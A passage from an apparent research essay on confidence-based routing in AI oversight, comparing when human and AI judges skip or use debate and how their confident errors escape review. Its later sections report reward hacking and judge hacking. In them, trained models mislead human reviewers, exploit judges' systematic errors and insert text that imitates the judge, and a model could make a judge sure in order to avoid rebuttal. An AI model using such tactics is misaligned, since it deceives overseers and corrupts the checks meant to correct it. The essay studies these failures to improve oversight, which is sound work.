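which is 0 at 50%, about 0.69 at 80% and about 1.47 at 95%. The margin is *c* if the choice is right and −*c* if it is wrong. Confident right answers therefore lie far to the right of zero, confident wrong answers lie far to the left, and unsure answers lie near the middle. A threshold τ removes everything between −τ and τ.

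Let *F*(*x*) be the fraction of answers with a margin of *x* or less. The accuracy of the answers that remain is

*A*(τ) = (1 − *F*(τ)) / (*F*(−τ) + 1 − *F*(τ)),

with confident right answers on top and all confident answers underneath.

The main theorem assumes that the distribution of margins is symmetric about its mean and "left-log-concave", which means that the logarithm of *F* is concave to the left of the mean. Bell curves, uniform distributions and symmetric mixtures of two bell curves meet this condition. Under these assumptions, raising the threshold never lowers accuracy if accuracy without a threshold is at least one half. If that starting accuracy is below one half, raising the threshold never increases accuracy and generally lowers it.

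To see why, call the mean μ. By symmetry, 1 − *F*(τ) equals *F*(2μ − τ), so the ratio of right to wrong answers above the threshold is *F*(2μ − τ) / *F*(−τ). Raising τ moves both points left by the same distance. Because *F* is left-log-concave, this shift shrinks it by a larger proportion at the point further left. When accuracy is below one half, μ is negative and 2μ − τ lies to the left of −τ, so raising τ removes a larger proportion of the right answers than of the wrong ones.

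Suppose the margins on a set of misconception questions follow a bell curve with mean −0.5 and standard deviation 1. Accuracy is then 31% across all answers, 22% across those with at least 80% confidence, and 13% across those with at least 95% confidence. If the mean is +0.5 instead, accuracy is 69%, 78% and 87% (all figures derived).

The theorem can fail without its condition on the shape of the distribution. Suppose 30 people in 100 know that Australia's capital is Canberra and are 99% sure, while the other 70 guess Sydney with 70% confidence. Accuracy is 30%, but a threshold of 80% would keep all the right answers and no wrong ones. The theorem also covers some skewed distributions, if the skew pushes in the same direction as the symmetric case, but this example skews the other way. Accuracy below one half is therefore a warning sign, but whether confidence misleads depends on how sure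 the well-informed minority is.

Jones and colleagues saw the predicted decline in a classifier trained to identify hair colour on CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. The classifier had learned to use gender as a clue, and it was right less than half the time on the combination of gender and hair colour where it did worst. As the researchers removed its less confident answers, overall accuracy rose, but accuracy on that combination fell further.

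Results on the other four datasets were less extreme. With bird photographs, chest X-rays and online comments, accuracy on the worst group rose at some confidence thresholds and fell at others. With pairs of sentences, it rose from 65% to 75% as the classifier abstained on half of all cases, while accuracy on the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%. The worst groups for the birds and X-rays started with accuracy above 50% but had distributions skewed towards confident errors, a case the theorem does not cover. When the researchers retrained their models to do about equally well on every group, dropping unsure answers raised accuracy on the worst groups too, but that training requires group labels.

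### A workload where the average looks healthy

In oversight, nobody labels misconception questions in advance, and they arrive mixed with everything else. Take a hypothetical workload of 1,000 questions, of which 900 are ordinary. The judge is right on 80% of the ordinary questions, and confidence reaches the threshold on 70% of the right verdicts and 30% of the wrong ones. On the other 100, which are misconception questions, the judge is right 30% of the time and the two shares swap, so that 30% of right verdicts and 70% of wrong ones reach the threshold. The results are as follows (all derived):

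| | Ordinary | Misconception | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wrong first verdicts | 180 | 70 | 250 |
| Questions skipped | 558 | 58 | 616 |
| Escaped errors | 54 | 49 | 103 |
| Escape share | 30% | 70% | 41% |
| Accuracy on skipped questions | 90% | 16% | 83% |

Misconception questions make up a tenth of the workload but account for nearly half of the escaped errors. An operator who looked only at the totals would see little sign of a problem. Skipped verdicts are right 83% of the time, compared with only 62% for first verdicts on the 384 questions that go to debate, so routing by confidence appears to work. The operator couldn't detect the problem from the skip rates either, because they are similar for ordinary questions (62%) and misconception questions (58%).

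The assumed reversal is stronger than the one Koriat measured in 2018. Swapping 70% and 30% gives an AUROC of 0.30 on the misconception questions, compared with the 0.432 he found. The next table varies only how confidence behaves on those 100 questions, and all its figures are derived.

| Misconception questions: share above threshold | Escaped errors among them | Share of all escaped errors |
|---|---|---|
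| 30% of right, 70% of wrong (as above) | 49 | 48% |
| 43% of right, 57% of wrong (close to Koriat's AUROC) | 40 | 43% |
| 50% of each (confidence uninformative) | 35 | 39% |
| 70% of right, 30% of wrong (as on ordinary questions) | 21 | 28% |

The reversal adds to the problem but does not cause most of it. Even if confidence were unrelated to correctness on misconception questions, 35 errors would go unchecked, because the judge is usually wrong on those questions and often sure. The average would still be misleading if the reversal were milder than in the first table.

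The share of misconception questions in the workload matters more. Under the original assumptions, a misconception question has a 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% chance of ending as an escaped error, compared with 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% for an ordinary question. If misconception questions were 1% of the workload, they would account for about 8% of escaped errors. At 5% of the workload they would account for 30%, and at 11% about half (derived).

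### How common misconception questions are

Koriat thinks questions that make people surer when they are wrong are rare in everyday life. In *When Reality Is Out of Focus*, he says the heuristic behind confidence is worth using because it is quick and fails on only "a few" items. When researchers drew two-choice questions at random from a topic, such as which of two European countries has the larger population, people got between 72% and 80% right. People were surer when wrong in his experiments largely because he sought out questions that would have this effect.

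Koriat made no effort to include misleading items in three of the 16 experiments, but some turned up anyway. In these experiments, students had to predict what most other people would say about their own preferences, beliefs or attitudes. Most students were wrong on 10 of 60 items about preferences, 4 of 60 about beliefs and 4 of 50 about attitudes, or between 7% and 17% of each set (derived). The tenth assumed in the workload falls within this range. Guessing other people's opinions is a special task, however, so these figures are weak evidence about factual questions.

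The fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues gives an estimate under conditions closer to real oversight. The majority vote of its unassisted raters was wrong on between 15% and 19% of all sentences, depending on which of the two published accuracies is correct, and on 29% of the 280 sentences where the AI rater had the lowest confidence (derived).

Chance explains part of this, because each vote combined only five or six ratings. But if every sentence had been equally hard and the raters had erred independently, a majority vote of five raters who were each right 75.1% of the time would have been right on about 90% of sentences (derived). The actual figure was lower, so the raters' mistakes tended to fall on the same sentences. Some of those may have been misconception questions, which most people would get wrong however many were asked. On others, raters may have been close to guessing,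 so a small panel would often be wrong even without a shared false belief. The published accuracies don't distinguish these two cases or show whether raters were surer when wrong.

Whether a question is misleading also depends on who is judging. The question of Australia's capital misled students in Haifa but would presumably not mislead many Australians. An operator therefore could not safely apply one group's list of misconceptions to another group.

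### From quizzes to judging AI output

Unlike a quiz participant, a person judging an AI's answer can usually read the reasoning, search for sources and take their time. A quick search should correct many mistakes like the belief that Sydney is Australia's capital, but a judge who is 95% sure has little reason to search.

More information and time may not be enough to prevent confident errors. In the line-length experiment with pairs, students could look at the lines for as long as they wanted but had no way to measure them. Some counted segments and assumed that the line with more segments was longer. A reviewer who checks a long proof or program by a plausible but unreliable sign could make a similar mistake, though these experiments did not test that. The geography questions showed another source of shared error. Many people believe that Lima is west of Miami because they picture South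 America directly below North America, when most of it lies further east. On the misconception items in that experiment, average confidence was about 80%, but accuracy was 34%.

Knowing more did not remove the effect among the 2008 students. Koriat split them into a less knowledgeable half, who got 53% of the questions right, and a more knowledgeable half, who got 63% right, and both halves showed the same reversal. All the students were psychology undergraduates, so the comparison does not extend to specialists working in their own field.

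In 2021 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, the best-known collection of misconceptions in AI research. They wrote its 817 questions, in 38 categories including health, law and finance, so that some people would answer falsely because of a mistaken belief. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people, and larger models generally did worse. These results suggested that models learn popular falsehoods from human writing, and that making them larger would not be enough to fix this. Those models are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

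The 94% is more relevant to human judges because it shows that the people in that comparison mostly avoided the traps. A question can mislead some people without misleading most of them, so TruthfulQA is a poor estimate of how often a human majority is wrong. Its headline scores also do not measure how sure people were.

Recent studies disagree about how far an AI judge's confidence can be trusted. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models stated 88% confidence on average and were right on 79% of questions, and accuracy rose strongly with confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Even when accuracy rises strongly with confidence overall, the relationship can reverse within a subset of questions, as the 1,000-question workload shows.

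Models can also repeat a misconception as consistently as people do. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) examined wrong answers to questions from TriviaQA, a large set of trivia. For each wrong answer, the model generated three more answers. All three supported the mistake in four of nine errors by a DeepSeek model and two of eight by a Claude Sonnet model. One of these errors named the wrong boxer, and another gave a false origin for the ambulance. The sample is small, but if routing had used agreement among these repeated answers as its confidence score, six of the 17 errors would have had a confidence of 100%, and no threshold would have sent them to debate.

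## Judges with strong prior beliefs: whether they ask for help and whether it corrects them

Sending a confidently wrong verdict to debate helps only if the debate changes the judge's mind. If confident judges rarely change their minds, or change them as often for the worse as for the better, routing loses little accuracy by letting them skip the debate. Psychologists have studied when people ask for advice, and two recent experiments measured how debate affects people who already hold beliefs about the topic.

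### When people ask for advice

In the simplest version of routing, the judge decides whether to ask for help. *Confidence, advice seeking and changes of mind in decision making* (Pescetelli, Hauperich and Yeung, 2021) tested how people make that choice. Twenty-four people in Oxford judged 480 times which of two briefly shown boxes contained more dots, and rated their confidence each time. In half of the blocks, they could then spend 1 point on advice, a recorded voice that named the left or right box. A correct final answer earned 5 points and a wrong one lost 5. The adviser was right about 85% of the time on easy trials and 75% on difficult ones, about 10 percentage points more often than the participants.

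With these payoffs, participants do best by buying advice only when their confidence is below a threshold. A participant with probability *p* of being right expects 10*p* − 5 points without advice. Buying advice from an adviser with accuracy *r* and following it brings 10*r* − 6 points on average. Buying is therefore better if *p* is below *r* − 0.1, which is 75% on easy trials and 65% on difficult ones (derived).

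Participants roughly followed this policy, buying advice about 80% of the time at the lowest confidence and never at the highest. Once the researchers accounted for confidence, trial difficulty had no detectable effect on whether participants bought advice.

Participants also bought advice more often when their first answer was wrong than when it was right. This result favours routing, because help went disproportionately to the errors. It happened because participants were somewhat less confident when they were wrong, averaging 14 on a 50-point scale for wrong answers and 18 for right ones.

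Unlike misconceptions, however, errors in counting dots come largely from noise in a brief glimpse, and a person who has seen the boxes badly tends to feel less sure. On the misconception questions that Koriat studied, people were surer of their wrong answers than of their right ones. If people still asked for help more when they felt less sure, they would ask less often when they were wrong on those questions. Pescetelli and colleagues did not use such questions, so their experiment did not test this prediction.

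Willingness to ask also varied widely. One participant bought advice on 1% of trials and another on 79%, although the experimenters kept accuracy and advice quality about equal across participants. Some people were also inconsistent, buying advice when fairly sure and declining it when unsure. People whose confidence better separated their right answers from their wrong ones asked more consistently (a correlation of 0.67). A rule that requests advice whenever confidence falls below a fixed threshold would remove the differences in willingness to ask, but it would not help a judge whose confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

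In other blocks, participants received free advice on most trials without requesting it. When the adviser disagreed with them, they changed their answer 32% of the time. Pescetelli and colleagues divided the trials into quarters by initial confidence. The rate of changing answers fell from 54% in the least confident quarter to 34%, 20% and 11% in the most confident. This is sensible if confidence is accurate, since someone with a 95% chance of being right should not defer to an adviser who is right 85% of the time. But someone who is confident and wrong will usually ignore the same advice.

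### Judges who could decline help from an AI

No published experiment seems to have let human judges decline a debate, so it is unclear whether they would ask for one the way these participants asked for advice. The experimenters in Oxford made sure that declining advice saved no time, but declining a debate would save a judge several minutes of reading. A judge with a long queue of questions might decline out of impatience and report high confidence to justify it.

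The nearest evidence comes from conversations with a single AI. Samuel Bowman and colleagues (2022) asked people difficult questions and let them consult a language model. These people did better than either the model alone or people without it. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reexamined those conversations. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, people who sent the model at most one message were more accurate than those who sent more. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

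That would be successful routing by the judge. But participants chose how long to talk and may have talked longest about the questions they found hardest, in which case the conversations did not cause the errors.

The pattern did not recur in a new experiment by the same researchers. They recruited 192 people online and asked each of them four two-choice questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants mostly knew little about these subjects and, without help, were right only 55% of the time. But they had a strong reason to trust the AI. The researchers told participants that the model was usually but not always right, and chose the questions so that its own answer was right on exactly three of the four.

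After talking to the model, participants were right 71% of the time, compared with the model's 75%. They were right on about 82% of the questions the model had answered correctly, but on only 72 of the 192 it had got wrong (38%, derived). In 20 of those 72 cases, the model happened to support the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, the participant caught the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer from what it said, or both.

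Half of the participants had first read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer. They moved less towards the model's answer than the other participants did, and in an exploratory analysis they did better on questions the model got wrong. Their overall accuracy was not significantly higher, and their final confidence matched their accuracy less well. Reading both sides can therefore reduce misplaced trust in an AI, although this was a one-turn exchange with no rebuttals. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people checked an AI's answers through online research and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

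### Whether confidence reveals a false belief

If judges with false beliefs were less sure of their answers, a confidence threshold would send them to debate. Human experiments by Carro and colleagues can be used to test this. The researchers chose ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft, and first asked each judge a general question, for example whether humans have built aircraft that can reliably exceed the speed of sound. The judge then chose between two specific statements: that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it paid for exploratory research and then decided such flights were not viable. People who think supersonic aircraft never worked are likely to pick the second statement, which is false.

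Judges rated their confidence from 0 to 100, received help and answered again. Two groups saw a debate, after which one answered the same question and the other answered a different question about the same development. A third group used consultancy. The table shows the results from before they received help.

| Group | General belief | Judges | Right at first | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
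| Debate, same question afterwards | True | 47 | 61.7% | 55.3 |
| | False | 45 | 20.0% | 61.2 |
| Debate, different question afterwards | True | 41 | 73.2% | 58.4 |
| | False | 48 | 31.3% | 48.5 |
| Consultancy | True | 48 | 60.4% | 57.8 |
| | False | 32 | 37.5% | 57.0 |

In the first group, judges with a false general belief were much less accurate than the others and somewhat more confident. This result is weak evidence because the pattern did not appear in the other two groups. In the consultancy group, confidence was almost the same, and in the remaining group, judges with a true belief were about ten points more confident. The judges gave all of these answers before the help, so the help cannot explain the differences.

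Across all three groups, judges with a false belief were right 28.8% of the time, with an average confidence of 55.3. The other judges were right 64.7% of the time, with an average confidence of 57.1 (derived). Because average confidence was nearly the same, a confidence threshold would probably have left similar fractions of both sets of verdicts unchecked. If confidence also didn't predict accuracy among the judges with a false belief, about seven in ten of their unchecked verdicts would have been wrong.

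These averages combine right and wrong answers, so they don't show how sure people were when they were wrong. The researchers also picked topics on which most people have only weak opinions. Average confidence was below 62, so many of these judges would have fallen below an 80% threshold and seen the debate anyway. The experiment is therefore better evidence about mild false beliefs than about firm ones.

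### How debate affected judges with a false belief

When judges faced the same question again, debate raised the accuracy of those with a false belief from 20.0% to 44.4%. Thirteen of the 45 moved from a wrong answer to the right one, and two moved the other way (derived). This improvement was not significant after Carro and colleagues corrected for their many comparisons (p = 0.163), although a simple sign test on this split alone gives a p of about 0.007 (derived). The improvement for all 92 judges together remained significant after the correction.

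Accuracy rose less among judges with a true belief, from 61.7% to 70.2%, mainly because fewer of them were wrong to begin with. Debate corrected 13 of 36 initial errors (36%) among judges with a false belief and 6 of 18 (33%) among judges with a true belief (derived). With so few cases, the true rates could differ considerably, but there is no sign here that a false background belief made an error harder to correct.

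A debate might also help judges answer later questions without one. Among judges with a false belief who went on to a different question about the same development, accuracy was 31.3% before the debate and 47.9% after. The difference was not statistically significant, and the two figures come from different questions. If the effect is real, debating one question about supersonic aircraft would prevent some confident errors on the next question about them.

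Carro and colleagues split the judges who had seen a debate by their confidence beforehand, into halves and at cut-offs of 50 and 70. As expected, the less confident judges improved more, by 3.8 to 4.6 percentage points depending on the split, but none of these differences was significant (all p > 0.15).

Judges' confidence after the debate predicted accuracy better than their confidence before it. Verdicts were right 61.3% of the time overall, 74.0% when the judge's final confidence was at least 75, and 75.0% when it was at least 85. Final confidence could help an operator choose which debated verdicts to review, though a quarter of the verdicts in the highest group were still wrong. It can't help the operator decide whether to skip a debate, because that decision has to be based on the judge's confidence beforehand.

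The kind of help also matters. Consultancy, in which the judge consults a single AI, raised average confidence from 57.4 to 73.4, while accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. If a rule exempted verdicts from further checks when the judge's confidence after consultation passed a threshold, more verdicts would skip those checks without being more accurate.

### AI judges with false beliefs

Carro and colleagues also gave AI judges true or false general beliefs in their instructions. The results were worse for routing than those from human judges. With a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 was right on only 13.1% of questions, but its average confidence was 82.8. With a true belief, it was right on 91.4%, with an average confidence of 86.6. An 80% confidence threshold would have left many verdicts unchecked in both conditions.

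In separate tests with panels of AI judges, the researchers measured how well the judges' confidence after the debate distinguished right verdicts from wrong ones. The AUROC was between 0.83 and 0.89 for judges with a true belief and between 0.10 and 0.37 for those with a false one. A false belief therefore made the judges much surer of their wrong verdicts than of their right ones. Koriat found a far weaker reversal, 0.432, for people on misleading questions.

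Debate did not reliably improve the accuracy of judges with a false belief. Claude Sonnet 4 corrected 13 of its 172 errors but changed 23 of its 26 right answers to wrong ones (derived), so its accuracy fell to 8.1%. GPT-5.2's accuracy also fell, from 16.7% to 5.6%. But accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 17.7% to 26.8% for GPT-4o, and it barely changed for Gemini 3 Flash.

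It is hard to know how much of this reflects belief. Each judge was instructed to answer from its assigned point of view, but also to revise that view if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept its view may only have been playing the assigned role. A model that picked up a misconception in training, with no instruction to defend it, might respond to debate quite differently.

### How often debate corrects a sure judge

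The most direct evidence on judges with strong prior beliefs comes from *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), which recruited Americans with opposing views of COVID-19. Half accepted the scientific consensus, and half thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. The judges assessed claims, for example that homemade cloth masks filter out less than surgical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o debated each claim over three rounds, one arguing that it was true and the other that it was false. Both cited sources, and the judge could question them. Fifty-one people judged 448 debates, which took about 11 minutes each.

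Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, with mainstream judges and sceptics each gaining about seven percentage points. The two groups were also about equally accurate before the debate, at 64.2% for mainstream judges and 62.0% for sceptics. Carro and colleagues found a much larger gap between judges with true beliefs and judges with false ones because they wrote questions whose answers depended on the general belief. Many of the COVID-19 claims did not depend on it, so knowing a judge's group would have helped little to predict the errors.

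Initial confidence mattered more. Rahman and colleagues published percentages for three confidence levels. The next table gives counts that reproduce all of those percentages and the overall totals. Every figure in the table is derived except the correction rates, the harm rates and the accuracy after debate.

| Initial confidence | Debates | Wrong at first | Correction rate | Harm rate | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
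|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–40 | 60 | 26 | 61.5% | 11.8% | 56.7% | 76.7% |
| 40–70 | 159 | 70 | 50.0% | 20.2% | 56.0% | 66.7% |
| 70–100 | 229 | 69 | 33.3% | 13.1% | 69.9% | 70.7% |

Debate raised accuracy by 20 percentage points among judges who started out least sure, but by less than one point among those who started out surest. It corrected 23 errors among the 229 confident verdicts but turned 21 right verdicts wrong, a net gain of two. At 11 minutes each, those debates took about 42 hours. The other 219 debates took about 40 hours and produced a net gain of 29 right verdicts (derived).

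Judges who were sure were therefore harder to correct, though help still corrected a third of their errors. There was almost no net gain because right verdicts outnumbered wrong ones by more than two to one, so even a small share of right verdicts turning wrong cancelled out almost all the corrections.

If a rule had skipped the debate whenever confidence was in the top band, 69 of the judges' 165 initial errors (42%) would have gone unchecked. Final accuracy would have been 69.6%, compared with 70.1% when every question went to debate (derived). Routing would have halved the work with almost no loss of final accuracy.

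### The break-even rule

The break-even point worked out earlier for MedQA can also be stated in terms of wrong verdicts. If *w* is the fraction of a group of verdicts that are wrong, *c* the correction rate and *h* the harm rate, debate raises accuracy only if

*w* > *h* / (*h* + *c*).

For the most confident COVID-19 judges, debate breaks even when 0.131 / (0.131 + 0.333), or 28%, of verdicts are wrong. About 30% of their verdicts were wrong, so debate did slightly better than break even. For the least confident judges, the break-even point was 16%, and 43% of verdicts were wrong (all derived).

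Debate helped in the top confidence band only because judges there were overconfident. If judges who claimed confidence between 70 and 100 had been right 85% of the time, the same correction and harm rates would have lowered their accuracy by about six points (derived). The case for debating everything a judge is sure about is therefore weaker when the judge's confidence tracks accuracy more closely.

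The 28% break-even point is a rough estimate. The correction rate rests on 69 errors and has a margin of error from about 22% to 44%, and the harm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 18%. The break-even point would be 15% at the favourable ends of these ranges and 45% at the unfavourable ends (derived). The data are compatible with a net effect on the sure judges anywhere from a loss of about five points to a gain of about seven, even before allowing for the fact that each person judged several debates (derived).

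Rahman and colleagues also screened the judges by first having 68 people work with a single AI consultant. They then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Less careful judges might be easier to mislead or less willing to reconsider, and either would raise the break-even point.

In the previous section's hypothetical workload, the judge skipped debate on 616 questions and got 103 of them wrong. At these rates (33.3% correction and 13.1% harm), debating all 616 would correct about 34 wrong verdicts and overturn about 67 right ones. The result differs sharply between the two kinds of question, so the mix of skipped questions matters (all derived).

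| Skipped questions | Number | Wrong | Corrected by debate | Spoiled by debate | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 558 | 54 | 18 | 66 | −48 |
| Misconception | 58 | 49 | 16 | 1 | +15 |
| All | 616 | 103 | 34 | 67 | −33 |

A debate that fails two times out of three is still well worth having on misconception questions, because there are so few right verdicts for it to overturn. The same debate does more harm than good on ordinary questions, where it would have to overturn fewer than 3.6% of right verdicts to break even (derived). That may be achievable, since Rahman and colleagues deliberately chose claims whose false versions sounded convincing, and judges would presumably be harder to talk out of an obvious truth. The calculation assumes that debate corrects wrong verdicts and overturns right ones at the same rates on both kinds of question, but no experiment has measured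 these rates separately for confident verdicts on misconception questions.

### Why feedback corrects confident errors more easily

These results seem to conflict with the hypercorrection effect, a well-known finding about memory. In 2001 Butterfield and Metcalfe reported that people who answer a question wrongly and then see the right answer are more likely to remember it if they had been sure of their wrong answer. The effect has appeared in children and adults, with general knowledge and classroom material, and in some studies lasted a week or more. If debate worked the same way, the judges who were sure and wrong would benefit most from it.

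Metcalfe and Eich (2019), in *Memory and truth*, ran experiments that help explain the difference. Students at Columbia University answered general-knowledge questions and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. After each answer, a word appeared in red for two seconds, and the students had to memorise it and recall it on a later test. In the first four experiments, when the first answer was wrong and the red word was right, the correlation between initial confidence and recall was between 0.26 and 0.32. A correlation of 0.29 means that when a student remembered the correction to one error and forgot the correction to another, the student had been more confident in the error whose correction they remembered about 64% of the time, leaving out ties (derived).

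A student who is shown the correct answer in red only has to remember it. The judge of a debate has to decide which of two debaters is right, and one of them defends the answer the judge already believes. A judge who is sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia will hear a fluent case for Sydney alongside the case for Canberra.

The experiments also suggest that the effect depends on whether people trust the feedback. Metcalfe and Eich sometimes showed false words in red, and at the end they asked the students which answer they now thought was true. One of the first four experiments labelled each red word as true or false, and in that one confident errors were still the most likely to give way to the right answer (a correlation of 0.25). In the other three, which had no labels, the correlation was only 0.08 to 0.10, and it differed reliably from zero only in the largest. A judge in a debate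 also has no labels, and knows that one of the two sides is wrong.

When students had made an error and the feedback gave them another wrong answer, they again remembered that answer better if they had been sure of their original mistake. When their original answer was right, confidence did not make false feedback easier to remember. Surprise may therefore make people attend closely to a correction, but it doesn't help them judge whether the correction is true.

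Rahman and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when a lone AI consultant contradicted the judge, a setup closer to feedback than debate is. When the consultant was right, 75% of judges who had been wrong changed their verdict, but when the consultant was wrong, 51% of judges who had been right also changed theirs. Across all levels of confidence, debate changed verdicts less often but more selectively, correcting 45% of errors and reversing 15% of right verdicts (derived). The comparison is imperfect because the debate judges were the selected group and had already practised with a consultant.

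To get the full benefit of hypercorrection, an operator would have to tell the judge the right answer with authority, so someone must already have established it. Operators can do this for past questions whose answers have since been verified, and confident judges may learn a great deal from seeing their mistakes on those. On a new question with no verified answer, the judge can rely only on the arguments.

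## Whether these are the errors oversight most needs to catch

Counted one for one, the confident errors in the COVID-19 debates look like a poor use of a debate's time. But a count treats every wrong verdict as equally bad, and some researchers think confident errors are worse than others. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), which describes an automated judge that accepts when confident and escalates when unsure, concludes that confident errors are a reason not to let any such judge settle consequential decisions alone. The argument for catching these errors before any others has four premises:

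1. Judges share these errors, so more votes from similar judges do not remove them.
2. A model trained on the verdicts learns to give answers that fit the judges' false certainty, so the errors become more common.
3. Nothing in the routed workflow reveals them.
4. Each one does more damage than an error by an unsure judge.

If all four hold, confidence-based routing saves effort by skipping review where it is most needed. But each can fail, and they fail under different conditions.

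### Errors that judges share

Take the hypothetical workload of 1,000 questions again, and suppose the operator adds more judges and takes a majority vote on each of the 616 skipped questions. The new judges are right on 80% of ordinary questions and 30% of misconception questions, like the first, and each answers independently. The errors that remain are as follows (all derived):

| Judges voting | Errors on 558 ordinary questions | Errors on 58 misconception questions |
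|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 | 49 |
| 3 | 40 | 49 |
| 7 | 14 | 52 |

Six extra judges remove about three quarters of the errors on ordinary questions. They slightly increase the number of errors on misconception questions, because most of them make the same mistake as the first judge.

Experiments with panels support the same conclusion. When Carro and colleagues grouped their human judges and took majority votes, the majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. If a router skipped the debate on a question, it would have to rely on the earlier vote. The researchers also built panels from copies of one AI model, instructing some to hold a true belief and the rest a false one. When most of the panel held the false belief, voting preserved the majority's error, and increasing the panel from three judges to seven made no significant difference.

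Discussion among the copies did not help, and forcing them to reach consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. In the seven-judge panels, outvoted judges gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time but adopted one only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed several models, they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and adopted one 27.8% of the time, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so it is unclear which kind of variety helped. Either way, the premise applies to judges who are alike, and an operator who can find judges that miss different errors has a partial remedy.

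Many confident errors may not be shared beliefs. Even a calibrated judge makes some confident errors through bad luck, and in the workload more than half of the escaped errors were on ordinary questions. In their 2024 experiments, Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates on TruthfulQA questions that their strongest AI judge had decided wrongly. Six of the errors arose because the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose a convenient interpretation. Two came from poor arguments by the honest debater and two from inattention by the judge. Of the remaining two, one came from a logical slip and the other from a lack of outside information. The researchers attributed none of the 12 to a stubborn false belief, although TruthfulQA's questions are designed to elicit misconceptions. But the judge made these errors after a debate, so they would not include any false beliefs that the debate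 had corrected.

Slips make up much of the total, but extra votes can remove them. With seven judges, misconception questions account for 52 of the 66 remaining errors, or 79% (derived). At the pace of the unassisted fact-checkers in the study by Jain and colleagues, however, six more human votes would take about 14 minutes per question (derived), longer than one of the COVID-19 debates. Extra votes are much easier to get from AI judges, but copies of one model are especially likely to share its mistakes.

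### What training does to a judge's blind spots

If a judge errs at random on 20% of questions, training a model on the verdicts still pushes it in the right direction, because the judge rewards the right answer more often than the wrong one. But a judge who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia rewards the wrong answer every time that question comes up, so training pushes the model toward the error.

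Judge hacking occurs when a model learns to exploit a judge's biases. Carro and colleagues cite *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), a theoretical paper by Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata, which shows that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. The paper proposes juries of diverse judges as a possible defence. Carro and colleagues note that their own debaters argued assigned statements, so their experiments did not test what happens when a debater can search for the claims a judge is most likely to get wrong.

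The best evidence with human judges dates from 2024, and its models are long out of date. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one small model to answer questions about long articles and another to write programs. The rewards imitated human approval. The rewards for answers came from models of human ratings, and the rewards for programs came from passing the two simplest tests available, because reviewers in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests. The researchers then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students to judge outputs from before and after training, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

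Training increased approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the outputs were right. People approved 41.0% of wrong answers about the articles before training and 65.1% after. With a second reward model, that rate rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. Approval of wrong programs rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Models rewarded for true correctness instead misled people far less, so the flawed reward was the likely cause.

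The study also recorded reviewers' confidence in steps of 25 percentage points. After the model was trained, reviewers approved more of its wrong answers about articles with 100% confidence. For wrong programs, the increase was mostly at 75% confidence, perhaps because reviewers knew the problems were hard. A rule that sends judgments below 80% confidence to debate would therefore have sent the errors approved at 75% but not those approved at 100%. Wen and colleagues treat the confidence results as preliminary because their bonuses discouraged people from reporting 50%.

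Later work with AI judges shows where the extra errors come from. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained very small models on school mathematics and rewarded solutions that a fixed judge accepted. After training with one judge, the smallest model had 91% of its solutions to new problems accepted, up from 57%, but only 25% were correct, down from 33%. The judges had accepted some wrong solutions from the start, and training led the models to produce more of them. One accepted solution was correct at every step except the last, where it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. Judges that were better at telling right solutions from wrong ones at the start were fooled less.

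Debate can slow this process. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) to train a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash on hard mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. When the judge saw only the solution, reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The model learned to insert comments that imitated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training about 90% of its outputs contained them.

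In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, rewarded for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong. The judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and the model held its peak accuracy of 74.7% instead of declining. The peak was 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded verified answers. The critic needed a word limit because without one it won almost every debate by writing at length.

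In that experiment, the critic challenged every solution. Confidence-based routing would remove the critic whenever the judge was sure, and the judge would then reward those solutions as it did without debate. By making the judge sure, a model could both win the verdict and avoid the rebuttal. No published experiment seems to have trained a model under such a rule, but a calculation illustrates the possible effect.

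Suppose a model answers "Sydney" to the question about Australia's capital, and the judges behave as on the misconception questions in the workload. Then 49% of them accept the answer and are sure, 21% accept it but are unsure, 21% reject it but are unsure, and 9% reject it and are sure. Debate changes verdicts at the rates that Rahman and colleagues found in their top confidence band for the sure judges and in their middle band for the rest. The chance that "Sydney" earns the reward is (derived):

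- with routing, 0.49 + 0.21 × 0.500 + 0.21 × 0.202 = 64%
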